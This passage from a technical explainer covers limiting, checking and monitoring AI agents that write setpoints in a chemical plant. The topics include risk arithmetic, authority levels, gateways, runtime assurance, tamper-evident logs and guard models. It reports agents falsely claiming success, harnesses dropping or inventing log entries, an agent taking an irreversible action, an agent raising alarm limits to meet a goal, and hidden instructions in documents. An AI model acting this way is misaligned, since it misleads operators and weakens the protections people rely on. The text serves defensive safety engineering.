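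The numbers here are illustrative and unsuitable for a real plant. The company tolerates 0.000005 accidents a year, or one in 200,000 years. Conventional control causes a dangerous upset 0.1 times a year, the operator's response fails 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives 0.0001 accidents a year without the safety function, so the safety function may fail at most 0.000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.05 of the time.

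| Arrangement | Upsets per year | Operator fails | Relief valve fails | Safety function may fail at most | Required SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 1 |
| Agent writes setpoints | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 5 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Agent writes setpoints, and the operator relies on its account of events | 1 | No credit | 1 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 | 3 |

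The operator gets no credit in the last row because an agent that caused the upset by misreading the situation will probably also describe it wrongly. If the plant owner installed such an agent and kept the old safety function, the expected accident rate would be 100 times the tolerable rate, or one accident in 2,000 years. Upgrading from SIL 1 to SIL 3 usually requires more sensors and valves and more frequent tests, so the owner may decide that giving the agent access to the setpoint is not worth the money.

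The last two rows count only the agent's upsets. Adding the 0.1 upsets a year from conventional control lowers the limits to about 4.5 in 1,000 and 4.5 in 10,000, but doesn't change the SILs.

IEC 61511 limits how much a plant may rely on its ordinary control system. Lundteigen explains that a plant may credit the control system with reducing the risk by at most a factor of 10, and may give it no credit if it caused the upset. The example gives it none. The standard also forbids a plant to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. The example's figure of 0.1 is just above that minimum. This second limit caps the benefit a plant can claim from a better AI model. Even if next year's agent made almost no mistakes, the plant would have to count at least 0.09 upsets a year from the control system that includes it.

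The definition of low demand also matters for the last row. With no credit for the operator, the safety function has to act once a year, so the hourly measure applies. A cautious calculation assumes that an upset will occur before a test reveals that the function has failed. Since the relief valve stops 99 accidents in 100, the function can be allowed to fail dangerously at most 0.0005 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which again requires SIL 3.

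Even without an agent, the operator's credit holds only if there is enough time to respond. If the vessel warms by 5 °C a minute, the operator has 84 seconds between the alarm at 88 °C and the shutdown at 95 °C. Companies typically want at least ten minutes before they credit an operator's response. For an upset this fast, the first row would lose the operator's credit too and require SIL 2.

The least certain number in the example is the agent's one upset a year. At 20 commands a day, the agent issues 7,300 a year. If it gets 10% wrong, as the open-weight models did in Hofmann and colleagues' test, it issues 730 wrong commands, and the example assumes that only one of them starts a dangerous upset. Whether this is realistic depends more on what the controller will accept than on the model. If the controller rejects every setpoint outside 76 to 82 °C, most wrong commands can do no worse than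 spoil a batch. The estimate can be corrected only slowly, because after two years without an upset the plant could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1.5 a year.

LOPA can therefore limit the physical harm an agent does even if no one understands the model. Whatever goes wrong inside the agent, it can injure people only by putting the process into a dangerous state, and other equipment is in place to respond to each of those states. This holds only if the engineers have identified every hazard and the protection layers are independent.

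### Has the plant found every hazard?

LOPA takes its list of dangerous events from the HAZOP or a similar study, so a hazard that nobody identified is left out of the calculations and may have no protection. In 2007, a runaway reaction destroyed a conventionally controlled reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida after its water cooling failed, and four people died. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not recognised the runaway hazard and that the vessel's pressure relief was inadequate for it.

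An agent makes the search harder in one respect, because it may do things that no control engineer would have programmed. Fortunately, the engineers do not need to predict its reasoning. They can list every value it is able to write and apply the guidewords to each. For the reactor, the results might look like this:

| Guideword | What the agent might do | Does the existing protection cover it? |
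|---|---|---|
| More | Set 90 °C instead of 80 °C | Yes: the alarm sounds at 88 °C, and the shutdown follows if the vessel reaches 95 °C |
| Less | Set 60 °C | Perhaps not: raw material may build up unreacted, then react all at once when the vessel warms |
| As well as | Raise the feed rate along with the temperature | Perhaps not: the designers may have sized the relief valve for the normal feed rate |
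| Other than | Change the setpoint of a different vessel | Only if that vessel has its own protection |

A hurried team would miss the second row, because cooling a hot reactor sounds safe. Shutting off the feed at 95 °C no longer helps much, because the dangerous quantity is already in the vessel. The team would have to add a shutdown that stops the feed at low temperature.

This method works for a few values but not for many. If each setpoint can be low, normal or high, 20 setpoints have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A HAZOP mostly considers one deviation at a time, which is reasonable when faults are rare and unrelated, but an agent can change several values together for a single mistaken reason. A plant owner who lets it write 20 setpoints can't claim to have identified every hazard unless other equipment blocks the dangerous combinations.

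### Are the layers independent?

Multiplying failure probabilities in LOPA is valid only if the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield in England and exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the control-room alarms did not sound because they relied on the same gauge. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working either.

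The resin plant could have the first of these faults. If the 88 °C alarm uses the controller's thermometer and that thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the controller will provide too little cooling and the alarm will not sound. The safety function will still work because it has its own thermometer, but the engineer cannot count the operator's response to the alarm as protection against this kind of upset.

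Even a rare shared cause of failure can add more risk than everything else in the calculation. In the second arrangement, the relief valve fails 1 time in 100 and the safety function 5 times in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both protections fail in 1 upset out of 20,000. But if, in 1 upset out of 1,000, hardened resin has both blocked the valve's inlet and insulated the thermometer, the probability that both protections fail rises to slightly more than 1 in 1,000, about 20 times higher.

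An agent can create shared causes of failure through the people who use it, even if it has no access to the safety system's network. Suppose the same agent writes setpoints, explains alarms and plans maintenance, and it misreads a manual and schedules the relief valve's test every four years instead of every year. By the arithmetic used for the thermometer, the valve is now four times as likely to fail. If one of the agent's setpoints then starts an upset and an operator asks about the valve, the agent will say that the valve's tests are up to date. The agent has then weakened two layers of protection, the valve and the operator.

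Checks around the agent can share its weaknesses too. Rule-based checks and a fallback program, like those in Vyas, Gill and colleagues' reactor test, are good control design. But if a plant ran both on the same computer as the agent, a single crash could stop all three, so the plant should not count them as separate layers in its LOPA.

The plant can restore some independence at low cost by giving the operator a separate panel that shows the second thermometer and sounds its own alarm. If the operator also practises responding to that alarm without consulting the agent, the plant may again be able to credit the operator with the factor of 10 for slow upsets. The reactor would then need a SIL 2 safety function instead of a SIL 3 one. The plant should also keep the agent from being the only author of test schedules, calibration sheets or anything else a protection layer depends on.

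### Letting AI help with safety work

AI can still help with the HAZOP. Finding hazards takes imagination and a lot of reading, and people get tired of both. An agent could go through ten years of the resin plant's maintenance records and propose deviations that the team had not considered, such as the build-up of unreacted material after a low setpoint. A safe rule would let it add rows to the HAZOP table but never delete any or mark any as resolved. A bad suggestion would then take up only a few minutes of the team's time. The team may still look less carefully because it expects the agent to have found everything, so people should draw up their own list first.

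Writing safety logic requires more caution, because an error could enter the safety function itself. IEC's summary of the new software part lists new requirements for offline support tools, and these may well apply to an agent that drafts such code. Engineers would still have to verify the program as strictly as one they had written themselves.

AI can also reduce the number of upsets. If the agent detects that the cooling jacket is clogging and the plant cleans it in time, upsets from conventional control might fall from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. Under IEC 61511, the plant could not use 0.05 in the calculation, because the minimum is 0.09. The reactor would still be safer, and the plant would not have weakened any protection because of the agent's advice.

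## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

Protection layers limit what a bad setpoint can do to the reactor. The plant can also limit which settings the agent can change, which often costs less than adding sensors and valves.

An agent's authority is the set of changes that the plant's equipment will accept from it. The system prompt does not limit this authority, because the model can ignore the prompt. To determine an agent's authority, engineers can ask what an attacker could change if they controlled the model and could send any text through the harness. All of those changes are within the agent's authority, even if the real model would never try to make them.

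Under this definition, an agent has authority over the reactor even if its only listed tool reads the historian, provided its harness can also run programs and its account has permission to write to the PLC. An agent that fills in the setpoint box but leaves the control-room operator to press Enter does not have that authority, because the setpoint doesn't change until the operator acts.

### Five steps of authority

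| Step | In the resin plant | Worst outcome | How the plant reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read exported data | Studies copies of temperature records and reports to engineers | The recipe leaks, or a wrong report misleads the engineers | Correct the report; nobody can recall a leaked recipe |
| 2. Advise | Recommends 78 °C to the operator on shift | The operator follows bad advice and causes an accident | Return to the old setting, if the process still allows it |
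| 3. Draft changes for approval | Prepares a setpoint change or a new PLC program | A reviewer approves a faulty draft, and it causes an accident | Restore the saved earlier version |
| 4. Write setpoints within fixed limits | Moves the reactor between 76 and 82 °C without asking | Permitted values combine into an upset that nobody foresaw | Cut off the agent's access and return to the last setpoint an operator entered |
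| 5. Alter control logic | Loads a new program into the PLC | The new program removes the limits, and nobody notices until an upset | Stop the process safely and reload a verified program from an offline copy |

Step 5 differs in kind from step 4 because an agent that can rewrite the controller's program can delete any limit the controller enforces. Only equipment outside the controller still constrains such an agent. A plant that wants help with programming can get it at step 3.

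The last column covers only settings and files. Returning the process itself to its earlier state can be much harder. Suppose an agent has held the reactor at 60 °C for three hours because its temperature setpoint had no lower limit. Changing the setpoint back to 80 °C takes a second, but warming the unreacted material in the vessel could start a runaway reaction. The safe way back might be to stop the feed and warm the vessel slowly. Engineers should work out such procedures before they give the agent access to a setpoint.

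*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating industrial language models, uses three levels of authority that correspond roughly to steps 2, 3 and 4. A model's authority may shrink during an episode, for example when the evidence gets worse, but a claim of need in the model's output can't increase it. If the resin plant's two thermometers give different readings, its agent should therefore drop from step 4 to step 2 until somebody finds out which one is wrong.

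They also warn that a model can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose an unacceptable action. An agent might recognise that a reactor is losing cooling and then recommend something that breaks the emergency procedure. A plant deciding whether to move an agent up a step should judge the actions the agent has proposed, and count a decision to wait or call a person as correct when the evidence was too weak to act on.

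### Zones, one-way links and keys

IEC 62443 is the main family of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under it, plant owners group equipment with the same security needs into zones and identify the communication paths, called conduits, between the zones. They then decide what may pass through each conduit. Zones are useful even behind an air gap, because the agent and the reactor's controller may share an internal network.

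The resin plant could put the safety instrumented system in one zone, the PLC and operator's screen in another, and the agent in a third with its own copy of the historian. The agent needs no conduit to the safety zone. The plant must also look for indirect routes, such as an engineer's computer that the agent can log in to and that can program the safety system.

In the 2017 Triton attack, attackers gained control of an engineering workstation at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used it to put malicious code into the plant's safety controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack. If the code had worked as intended, the attackers could have disabled the safety controllers' protection and then caused an accident. An agent with the same access might do similar damage by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a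 document.

For steps 1 and 2, the plant can use a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no return fibre. The historian sends its records through the diode to the agent's copy. Since the agent's side can't send a request for missing data, the sender may have to transmit everything more than once. CISA and its partners recommend this pattern of pushing data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network.

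A diode cannot support step 4, because a setpoint has to travel back to the controller. The plant therefore needs a second path, and the diode no longer isolates the controller from the agent. That path should run through a gateway, a small computer that accepts one kind of message and discards everything else.

The gateway has to identify who sent each command. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A separate identity lets the plant withdraw one agent's access without locking anybody else out, and keeps the agent's commands distinct from the operator's in the historian. It also helps with the confused deputy problem, in which somebody without permission to do something gets a more privileged program to do it. For example, a contractor who isn't allowed to change the setpoint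 might ask the agent to change it. To prevent this, the gateway should accept a command only if both the agent and the person asking have permission.

The agent's tool list should be short and specific. If a tool can write to any address, the agent can get thousands of values wrong, rather than just the one it could get wrong with a tool that only sets the reactor temperature. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on a simulated plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. The agents could change eight setpoints within fixed ranges, adjust the feed, start a standby pump, request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. They had no tool for retuning a controller, moving a valve directly or changing the threshold of a safety function.

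Many controllers also have a physical key switch. The controller typically rejects new programs from the network when the switch is set to "run" and accepts them when it is set to "program". At the plant that Triton hit, the safety controllers' switches were set to "program". The resin plant should keep its switches on "run" and the keys in a locked cabinet, which would prevent the agent from carrying out step 5. However, the switch may not block setpoint changes, and on some models it doesn't block every kind of program change, so engineers need to test their own.

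### When an agent's action counts as a change

Management of change is the formal review that a plant requires before anyone changes equipment, logic or procedures. Someone describes the change and the reason for it, engineers assess its effect on safety, and a named person approves it. The plant then updates its drawings and trains the people affected. CISA and its partners suggest feeding an AI system's recommendations into this existing process.

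The plant could not operate if every setpoint adjustment needed such a review, so plants usually review a range once and let operators work within it. They can do the same for an agent. The review should cover the range of 76 to 82 °C, how fast the setpoint may move, and the decision to let an agent move it at all. After that, moving from 80 to 82 °C for one batch is normal operation, but moving to 84 °C needs a new review.

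If the agent keeps the reactor at 82 °C for every batch from March onwards, each command is within the allowed range, but together the commands change the recipe, and a new recipe needs a review. A controller can't easily detect this, so someone should compare the monthly average temperature with the recipe. Raising an alarm limit always needs a review, even by one degree, because the operator's response depends on that limit.

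Agents can also produce drafts faster than people can review them. If an agent drafts 30 logic changes a week and each takes two hours to review, the plant needs 60 hours of engineers' time a week. The plant should limit the number of drafts instead of shortening the reviews.

### One setpoint change, check by check

Suppose the reactor is steady at 80 °C and the control-room operator asks the agent to lower it by 2 degrees. The plant has installed the limits for step 4 but still requires the operator's confirmation, so the agent is at step 3. A correct proposal of 78 °C would go through these checks:

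1. The harness confirms that the model has called a tool on its list, with a number in the right place.
2. The gateway verifies the agent's keys and checks that the operator who is logged in may change this setpoint.
3. The gateway checks the state of the plant. No alarm is active, and the two thermometers agree to within a degree.
4. The gateway checks the value. It is between 76 and 82 °C, it differs from the current setpoint by no more than 2 degrees, and the last change was more than 30 minutes ago.
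5. The operator sees "80 to 78" on the screen and confirms.
6. The controller checks the range again in its own program, then lowers the setpoint by half a degree a minute. An immediate drop of 2 degrees would open the cooling valve by ten percentage points at once.
7. The safety instrumented system takes no part unless the vessel reaches 95 °C. If it does, its commands override the controller's.
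8. The valve moves, and the operator watches the temperature to make sure that it falls.

A proposal of 90 °C would fail at the fourth check. If a bug in the gateway let it through and the operator confirmed it without looking, the controller would still reject it. Engineers should enter the limits separately in the gateway and the controller, because a typing error in a shared file would defeat both checks.

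The controller should reject an out-of-range value instead of changing it to the nearest permitted one. Programmers often write limits as min(82, max(76, *requested value*)), which turns a request for 90 into 82. A nonsensical request would then make the reactor run as hot as the rules allow, whereas rejecting the request would leave the reactor at 80.

Only the operator can catch a dropped minus sign, because 82 °C passes every automatic check. The eighth check exists because a correct command can fail to take effect. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a safety function could order a vent valve to open fully while a fault kept the valve from passing enough gas.

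Tests on 20 fault scenarios suggest that checks by ordinary software are worth adding. When no agent intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When the model GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions and its commands were checked only for format and range, the plant stopped in nine. Adding rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced this to five. Those rules required every command to cite measurements from a trusted record, and the model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence. When the same model reviewed its own proposals in a second call, the plant stopped in eleven.

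The pattern was similar with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that an isolated plant could run, though the agents decided less often. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios without extra checks, in 7 with the rules and in 15 when the model reviewed itself. Each combination ran only once, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, though the drop from 13 to 7 is less likely to be.

Vyas and Mercangöz caution that keeping each setpoint within its range does not guarantee that the process will stay safe. It may be safe to run the reactor at 82 °C or to increase the feed by 10%, but not to do both.

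### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance deals with this problem by checking the state of the process as well as the command. A monitor tracks the process while a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, runs it. If the process approaches the edge of a region known to be safe, a simple, verified controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008) traces this design, called Simplex, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, engineers have since applied runtime assurance to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

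For example, a fast program that nobody has proved correct can sort a list, and a checker then looks for items that are missing or out of order. If it finds any, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the original list. The final result is always correct, even when the fast program makes mistakes.

Not every design waits and then switches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, also describes filters that adjust the complex controller's commands gradually to keep the system within its safety constraints. With either method, four conditions have to hold:

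- The monitor gets true measurements, preferably from its own sensors.
- Engineers can show that the backup controller will recover the process from anywhere in the safe region.
- The switch happens early enough for the backup to work.
- The complex controller cannot alter the monitor or the backup.

The resin plant already has part of such a system. Its PLC is simple and runs the reactor well at a fixed setpoint. If the agent behaves strangely, the plant can cut off its access and let the PLC return the reactor to 80 °C. The safety instrumented system also resembles a backup controller, but it stops production instead of continuing it. The fallback program in Vyas and colleagues' reactor study differs from both because it takes over when the agent runs out of acceptable proposals, whatever the temperature.

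The hard part in a chemical plant is finding the edge of the safe region. Suppose the backup shuts off the feed and opens the cooling valve fully, and the vessel must stay below 95 °C. If the temperature is rising by *r* degrees a minute and cooling takes *d* minutes to stop the rise, the backup must take over before the vessel reaches

95 − *r* × *d*

The table uses invented delays of one minute for a clean cooling jacket and two for a clogged one.

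| Rate of warming | Latest takeover, clean jacket | Latest takeover, clogged jacket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C a minute | 94 °C | 93 °C |
| 3 °C a minute | 92 °C | 89 °C |
| 5 °C a minute | 90 °C | 85 °C |

The temperature above which a vessel can't be recovered varies. A vessel at 87 °C and warming by 5 °C a minute is recoverable when its jacket is clean, but not six months later when the jacket has clogged. In the worst case, the backup has to take over before the alarm sounds at 88 °C. The formula is also too generous, because the reaction speeds up as the vessel warms, so *r* grows during the delay.

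Clogging can also make a permitted setpoint impossible to reach. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated reactor whose cooling valve opens wider to compensate for fouling until it is fully open. Lowering the temperature setpoint then has no effect, and the plant has to reduce the feed.

The amount of unreacted material is a bigger problem, because the thermometer can't measure it. Two vessels may both be at 80 °C while one contains three times as much unreacted material, and only the one with less is safe. The plant can estimate the amount from the feed and the heat removed, but the monitor then depends on that estimate.

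Engineers can handle such uncertainty by choosing a small region that they are sure is safe, but this gives the complex controller less freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a study of mobile robots, notes that the controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers can certify the region from which the backup can recover. In the resin plant, a very cautious region might be 79 to 81 °C with the feed at its normal rate. An agent confined to that region would be safe, but it could change so little that there would be little reason to install it.

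### The six agencies' advice

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The examples in the last column are for the resin plant.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An agent that plans maintenance can also write setpoints |
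| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The gateway checks permissions at login and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | Told to reduce alarms, it proposes raising their limits |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent misreads a flow, and another plans the night's production from it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents contributed to a setpoint, and the logs don't show how |

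The agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, extending an agent's access in phases and revoking access after failures. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

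This is good advice for a plant. The agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure and industry as well as government, although it concerns agents in IT environments and its examples are tasks such as approving purchases and handling support tickets. Reversibility matters even in everyday tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an August 2026 incident in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. In a plant, even a setting that is easy to reverse may ruin a batch before someone changes it back.

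Two of the agencies' recommendations need adjusting for a plant. They want agents to stop and call a person when uncertain. In an office, stopping usually leaves everything as it was, but an agent that stops halfway through a plant start-up may leave one valve open and the next one closed. Each sequence therefore needs safe stopping points. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. Vyas and Mercangöz's results cast doubt on whether this helps when both agents use the same model, so a plant should at least have ordinary software make the final check.

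### The case for giving agents more authority

Some faults develop too quickly for a person to approve each response. In the fastest of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a pump on the distillation column failed and the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm the same kind of fault. That leaves less than five minutes for the agent to propose a response, the operator to understand and approve it, and the standby pump to take effect. An operator dealing with a dozen other alarms might not approve the response in time.

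The agents prevented many stops in that study, so refusing them authority has a drawback. But a stop is usually a safe outcome, and most of the losses Vyas and Mercangöz calculated came from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop. They also paused the simulated plant while the agent worked, so the study does not show that the agent would have been fast enough for a running plant.

A language model is also too slow for the fastest faults. A few lines of ordinary logic can start a standby pump within seconds of the main one failing. The case for step 4 is therefore strongest for faults that leave enough time for the agent to act but not for a human to approve, and that vary too much for engineers to program a response in advance. A plant owner who wants to give an agent this authority should be able to name some of these faults. More authority won't help if no available action works. In four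 scenarios where the column's condenser had lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated could save the situation.

Keeping an agent at step 2 may also be less cautious than it looks. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the agent effectively controls the reactor without the limits that would apply at step 4. The operator's permitted range is wider than the agent's, so an agent that can't write 90 °C itself can still recommend it to the operator, who can.

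Suppose an agent at step 2 makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and the operator catches one. The other four reach the reactor, and any of them may be outside the range of 76 to 82 °C. At step 4, all five would reach the controller, but it would reject any value outside that range. If the agent's worst errors are wildly wrong numbers, the plant could be safer at step 4 than at step 2.

The plant can keep the operator's judgement and still apply the limits by having the gateway check the agent's recommendations before they appear on the screen and withhold any value the agent would not be allowed to write. It should also record how often operators accept the advice. If they have accepted all of the last 200 recommendations, engineers should assess the agent's risks as if it were writing the setpoints itself. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether the advice was good, so somebody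 also has to check how many of the 200 recommendations were wrong.

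## Monitoring the agent from inside the plant

The provider is absent, so people at the plant have to find the agent's wrong recommendations and commands themselves. They can watch the text going into and out of the model, the actions the harness carries out, or the physical process.

| What to watch | In the resin plant | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompts, documents the agent read, its reasoning and answers | Bad advice, misunderstood requests, hidden instructions in a manual | Whether the stated reason is the real one, and whether the plant did what the agent reported |
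| Actions | Tool calls and setpoint writes | Forbidden commands, or an unusual number of commands | Whether a permitted command suits the process at that moment |
| Process | Temperatures, flows, valve positions | Physical trouble, whatever its cause | Who or what caused it, and mistakes that have had no physical effect yet |

The agent's explanation, the value it sets and the plant's response can all look normal while something goes wrong. Suppose a batch is coming out slightly dark, and the agent proposes lowering the reactor from 80 to 78 °C. The explanation is chemically sound, the value is within the permitted range, and the vessel settles at 78 °C. But this week's raw material comes from a new supplier and reacts more slowly, so at 78 °C it builds up unreacted in the vessel. The only sign is that the cooling water carries away less heat than the feed should produce, and nobody will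 notice unless the plant calculates the difference.

The agent's own reports are weak evidence of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announced success when the task had failed. On one benchmark, these false reports accounted for 3% of failures in one type of task and 45 to 48% in others. Models that reason at length made the same error, and their reasoning often consisted of arguments that the job was done rather than checks. A plant can easily check whether a command was accepted. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent on a research institute's air-handling plant, built from commercial equipment, where the software writes a setpoint, reads it back and records the command whether or not it was accepted. Reading the value back confirms that the controller has the new setpoint, though the valve may still be stuck.

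### A record that somebody can use

In section 4.1 of their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners advise plant owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs with timestamps, and give the AI an identity in the logs distinct from any ordinary user or machine.

The log needs more detail if the agent can change a setpoint. A usable entry might contain the following if the agent dropped a minus sign and the operator approved the change without looking at it.

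| Field | Example entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:12:07, from the clock the historian uses | Which temperatures came before and after |
| Identity | The reactor agent, acting for the night operator | Who asked, and what carried out the request |
| Versions | Fingerprint of the model file; versions of the system prompt and tools | Whether engineers can repeat the error |
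| Prompt | "Lower the reactor temperature by 2 degrees" | Whether the request was wrong |
| Retrieved documents | Batch sheet 14, revision 3 | Whether a document misled the model |
| Tool call | Adjust setpoint, +2 | Where the sign changed |
| Approver | Night operator, 03:12:15, shown "80 to 82" | What exactly the operator approved |
| State before | 80.0 °C, valve 40% open, no alarms | Whether the change made sense at the time |
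| State after | Setpoint reads 82; vessel at 81.9 °C after 20 minutes | Whether the command took effect |

With only the historian's record, an investigator might reasonably blame the operator.

The approval has to refer to the exact value. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented case in which an agent emails a document after somebody clicks to confirm in its chat window. The company's permission server has no matching approval for that recipient and attachment, so the click doesn't prove that the email was authorized. The resin plant's gateway should likewise store an approval of "80 to 82". The approval should also expire, because the reactor may be in a different state at 03:40 than it was when the change was approved at 03:12. In four demonstration runs with a small local Llama model, the rule-based monitor in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) blocked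 a destructive action when the approval was missing or out of date.

Zhao also explains why a statement like "an operator approves every setpoint change" can't be checked until it specifies a policy, a period, named sources of records and a rule for deciding whether it is true. The resin plant could say instead that, from 1 to 31 March, every write from the agent's account matched an operator's approval of that value within the previous two minutes, under version 3 of the policy. If the approval log is complete, one write without a matching approval would disprove this, while confirming it requires matching every write to an approval. If an hour of the log is missing, nobody can check the writes from that hour, and the reviewer should report the gap as a separate finding.

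Official standards are less specific. Zhao points out that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would be enough to answer a given question. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft by September 2026.

Storage is a small expense. At 10 kilobytes an action, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day produces about 7 gigabytes a year.

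### Making the record hard to falsify

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint completely. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses hashes to expose tampering:

1. Each new entry gets the next number in sequence.
2. The software computes a hash from the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash, and stores the result with the entry.
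3. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

If somebody changes the setpoint in entry 500 from 82 to 78, the entry's hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. A person with full control of the computer could still recompute the whole chain, so the plant has to keep the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach. The hash is only 64 characters long, so even behind an air gap somebody can easily print it every Friday and post it to head office or the insurer. Write-once storage, which prevents a file from being overwritten before a set date, adds protection against deletion.

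The outside copy matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, a log that an organisation keeps entirely by itself still requires outsiders to trust that organisation. The plant can still delete old recipes from the log without breaking the hash chain if, as in the *aiAuthZ* design, the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive text rather than the text itself.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit the model's reply from its records in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28. Records can also be incomplete without deliberate falsification. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected replies in the wrong format and recorded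 neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading is a poor way to find altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, panels of three people noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched records. Keeping a separate log outside the harness worked far better. In a test on new records, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

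The resin plant already has most of what it needs for such a comparison. The controller or gateway can log every write it receives, and the server that runs the model can log every request, like the Google gateway Sambi describes. A program can compare these logs with the harness's own each night. If the harness lists 19 setpoint writes and the controller lists 20, somebody has to find out where the extra one came from.

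Reviewers should be able to read the logs without gaining a route to the reactor. A data diode can copy them to a computer outside the control network, where gaps in the sequence numbers will reveal any lost entries. That computer also needs protection, because the logs contain much of the recipe.

### Guard models and rules

A guard model is a second model that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. Several are small enough to run on site. Most look for harmful language, so they are poorly suited to a reactor, where a dangerous command may contain none.

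*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested two of them on commands for industrial controllers. The table shows how many commands each flagged.

| Type of command | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | 53 of 87 | 85 of 87 |
| Claims approval without evidence | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sets a value outside its permitted range | 4 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
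| Breaks an interlock in some machine states | 0 of 28 | 12 of 28 |
| Harmless under normal conditions | 2 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

Granite Guardian looks better in every row except the last, where it flagged more than half of the harmless commands. That is too many false alarms for a filter on everything the agent does. Neither guard had been given the permitted ranges or the state of the machine, and some commands can't be judged without them. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is fine when the light beam guarding the machine is clear, but dangerous when someone has just reached through it.

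Taukoor and colleagues made 15 pairs of cases, each with the same command in a safe and an unsafe machine state, and asked four open-weight models to allow or deny each command. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the cases apart. With it, the best model got both answers right in 13 pairs and the worst in none. A simple program that applied the plant's rules got all 15 pairs right, but the researchers had used those same rules to define the right answers. The result confirms that the program had enough information, but does not show whether the rules would keep a real machine safe.

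The test also shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. One model, given only the text, denied every command. This would stop the plant, yet the model scored 66% because two-thirds of the cases were unsafe.

Tests on office and coding agents give a wider range of error rates:

- In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of misuse spread over several steps, at a setting meant to keep false alarms to 10%. At the same limit it caught only 49% of prompt injections, and Qwen3Guard caught 24%.
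- *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless tool outputs. One flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of the outputs in one set of agent tasks and 67% in another.
- *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which general-purpose rules caught about 70% of attacks and also fired on 29% of harmless runs.
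- The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) raised false alarms only 0.5% of the time, but it rescued just 20% of the agents' failures.

A vendor's figure for web pages or email is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a table of valve positions. The plant should test any detector on a month of its own records before buying it.

The timing of alerts also matters. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested a set of 847 text patterns that flagged 86% of coding agents' rogue runs. More than three-quarters of the patterns' alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, so they were false alarms that happened to precede a true violation. A late alert doesn't help a plant either, because a bad setpoint reaches the controller in seconds. Checks on writes therefore have to run before the gateway passes the command on.

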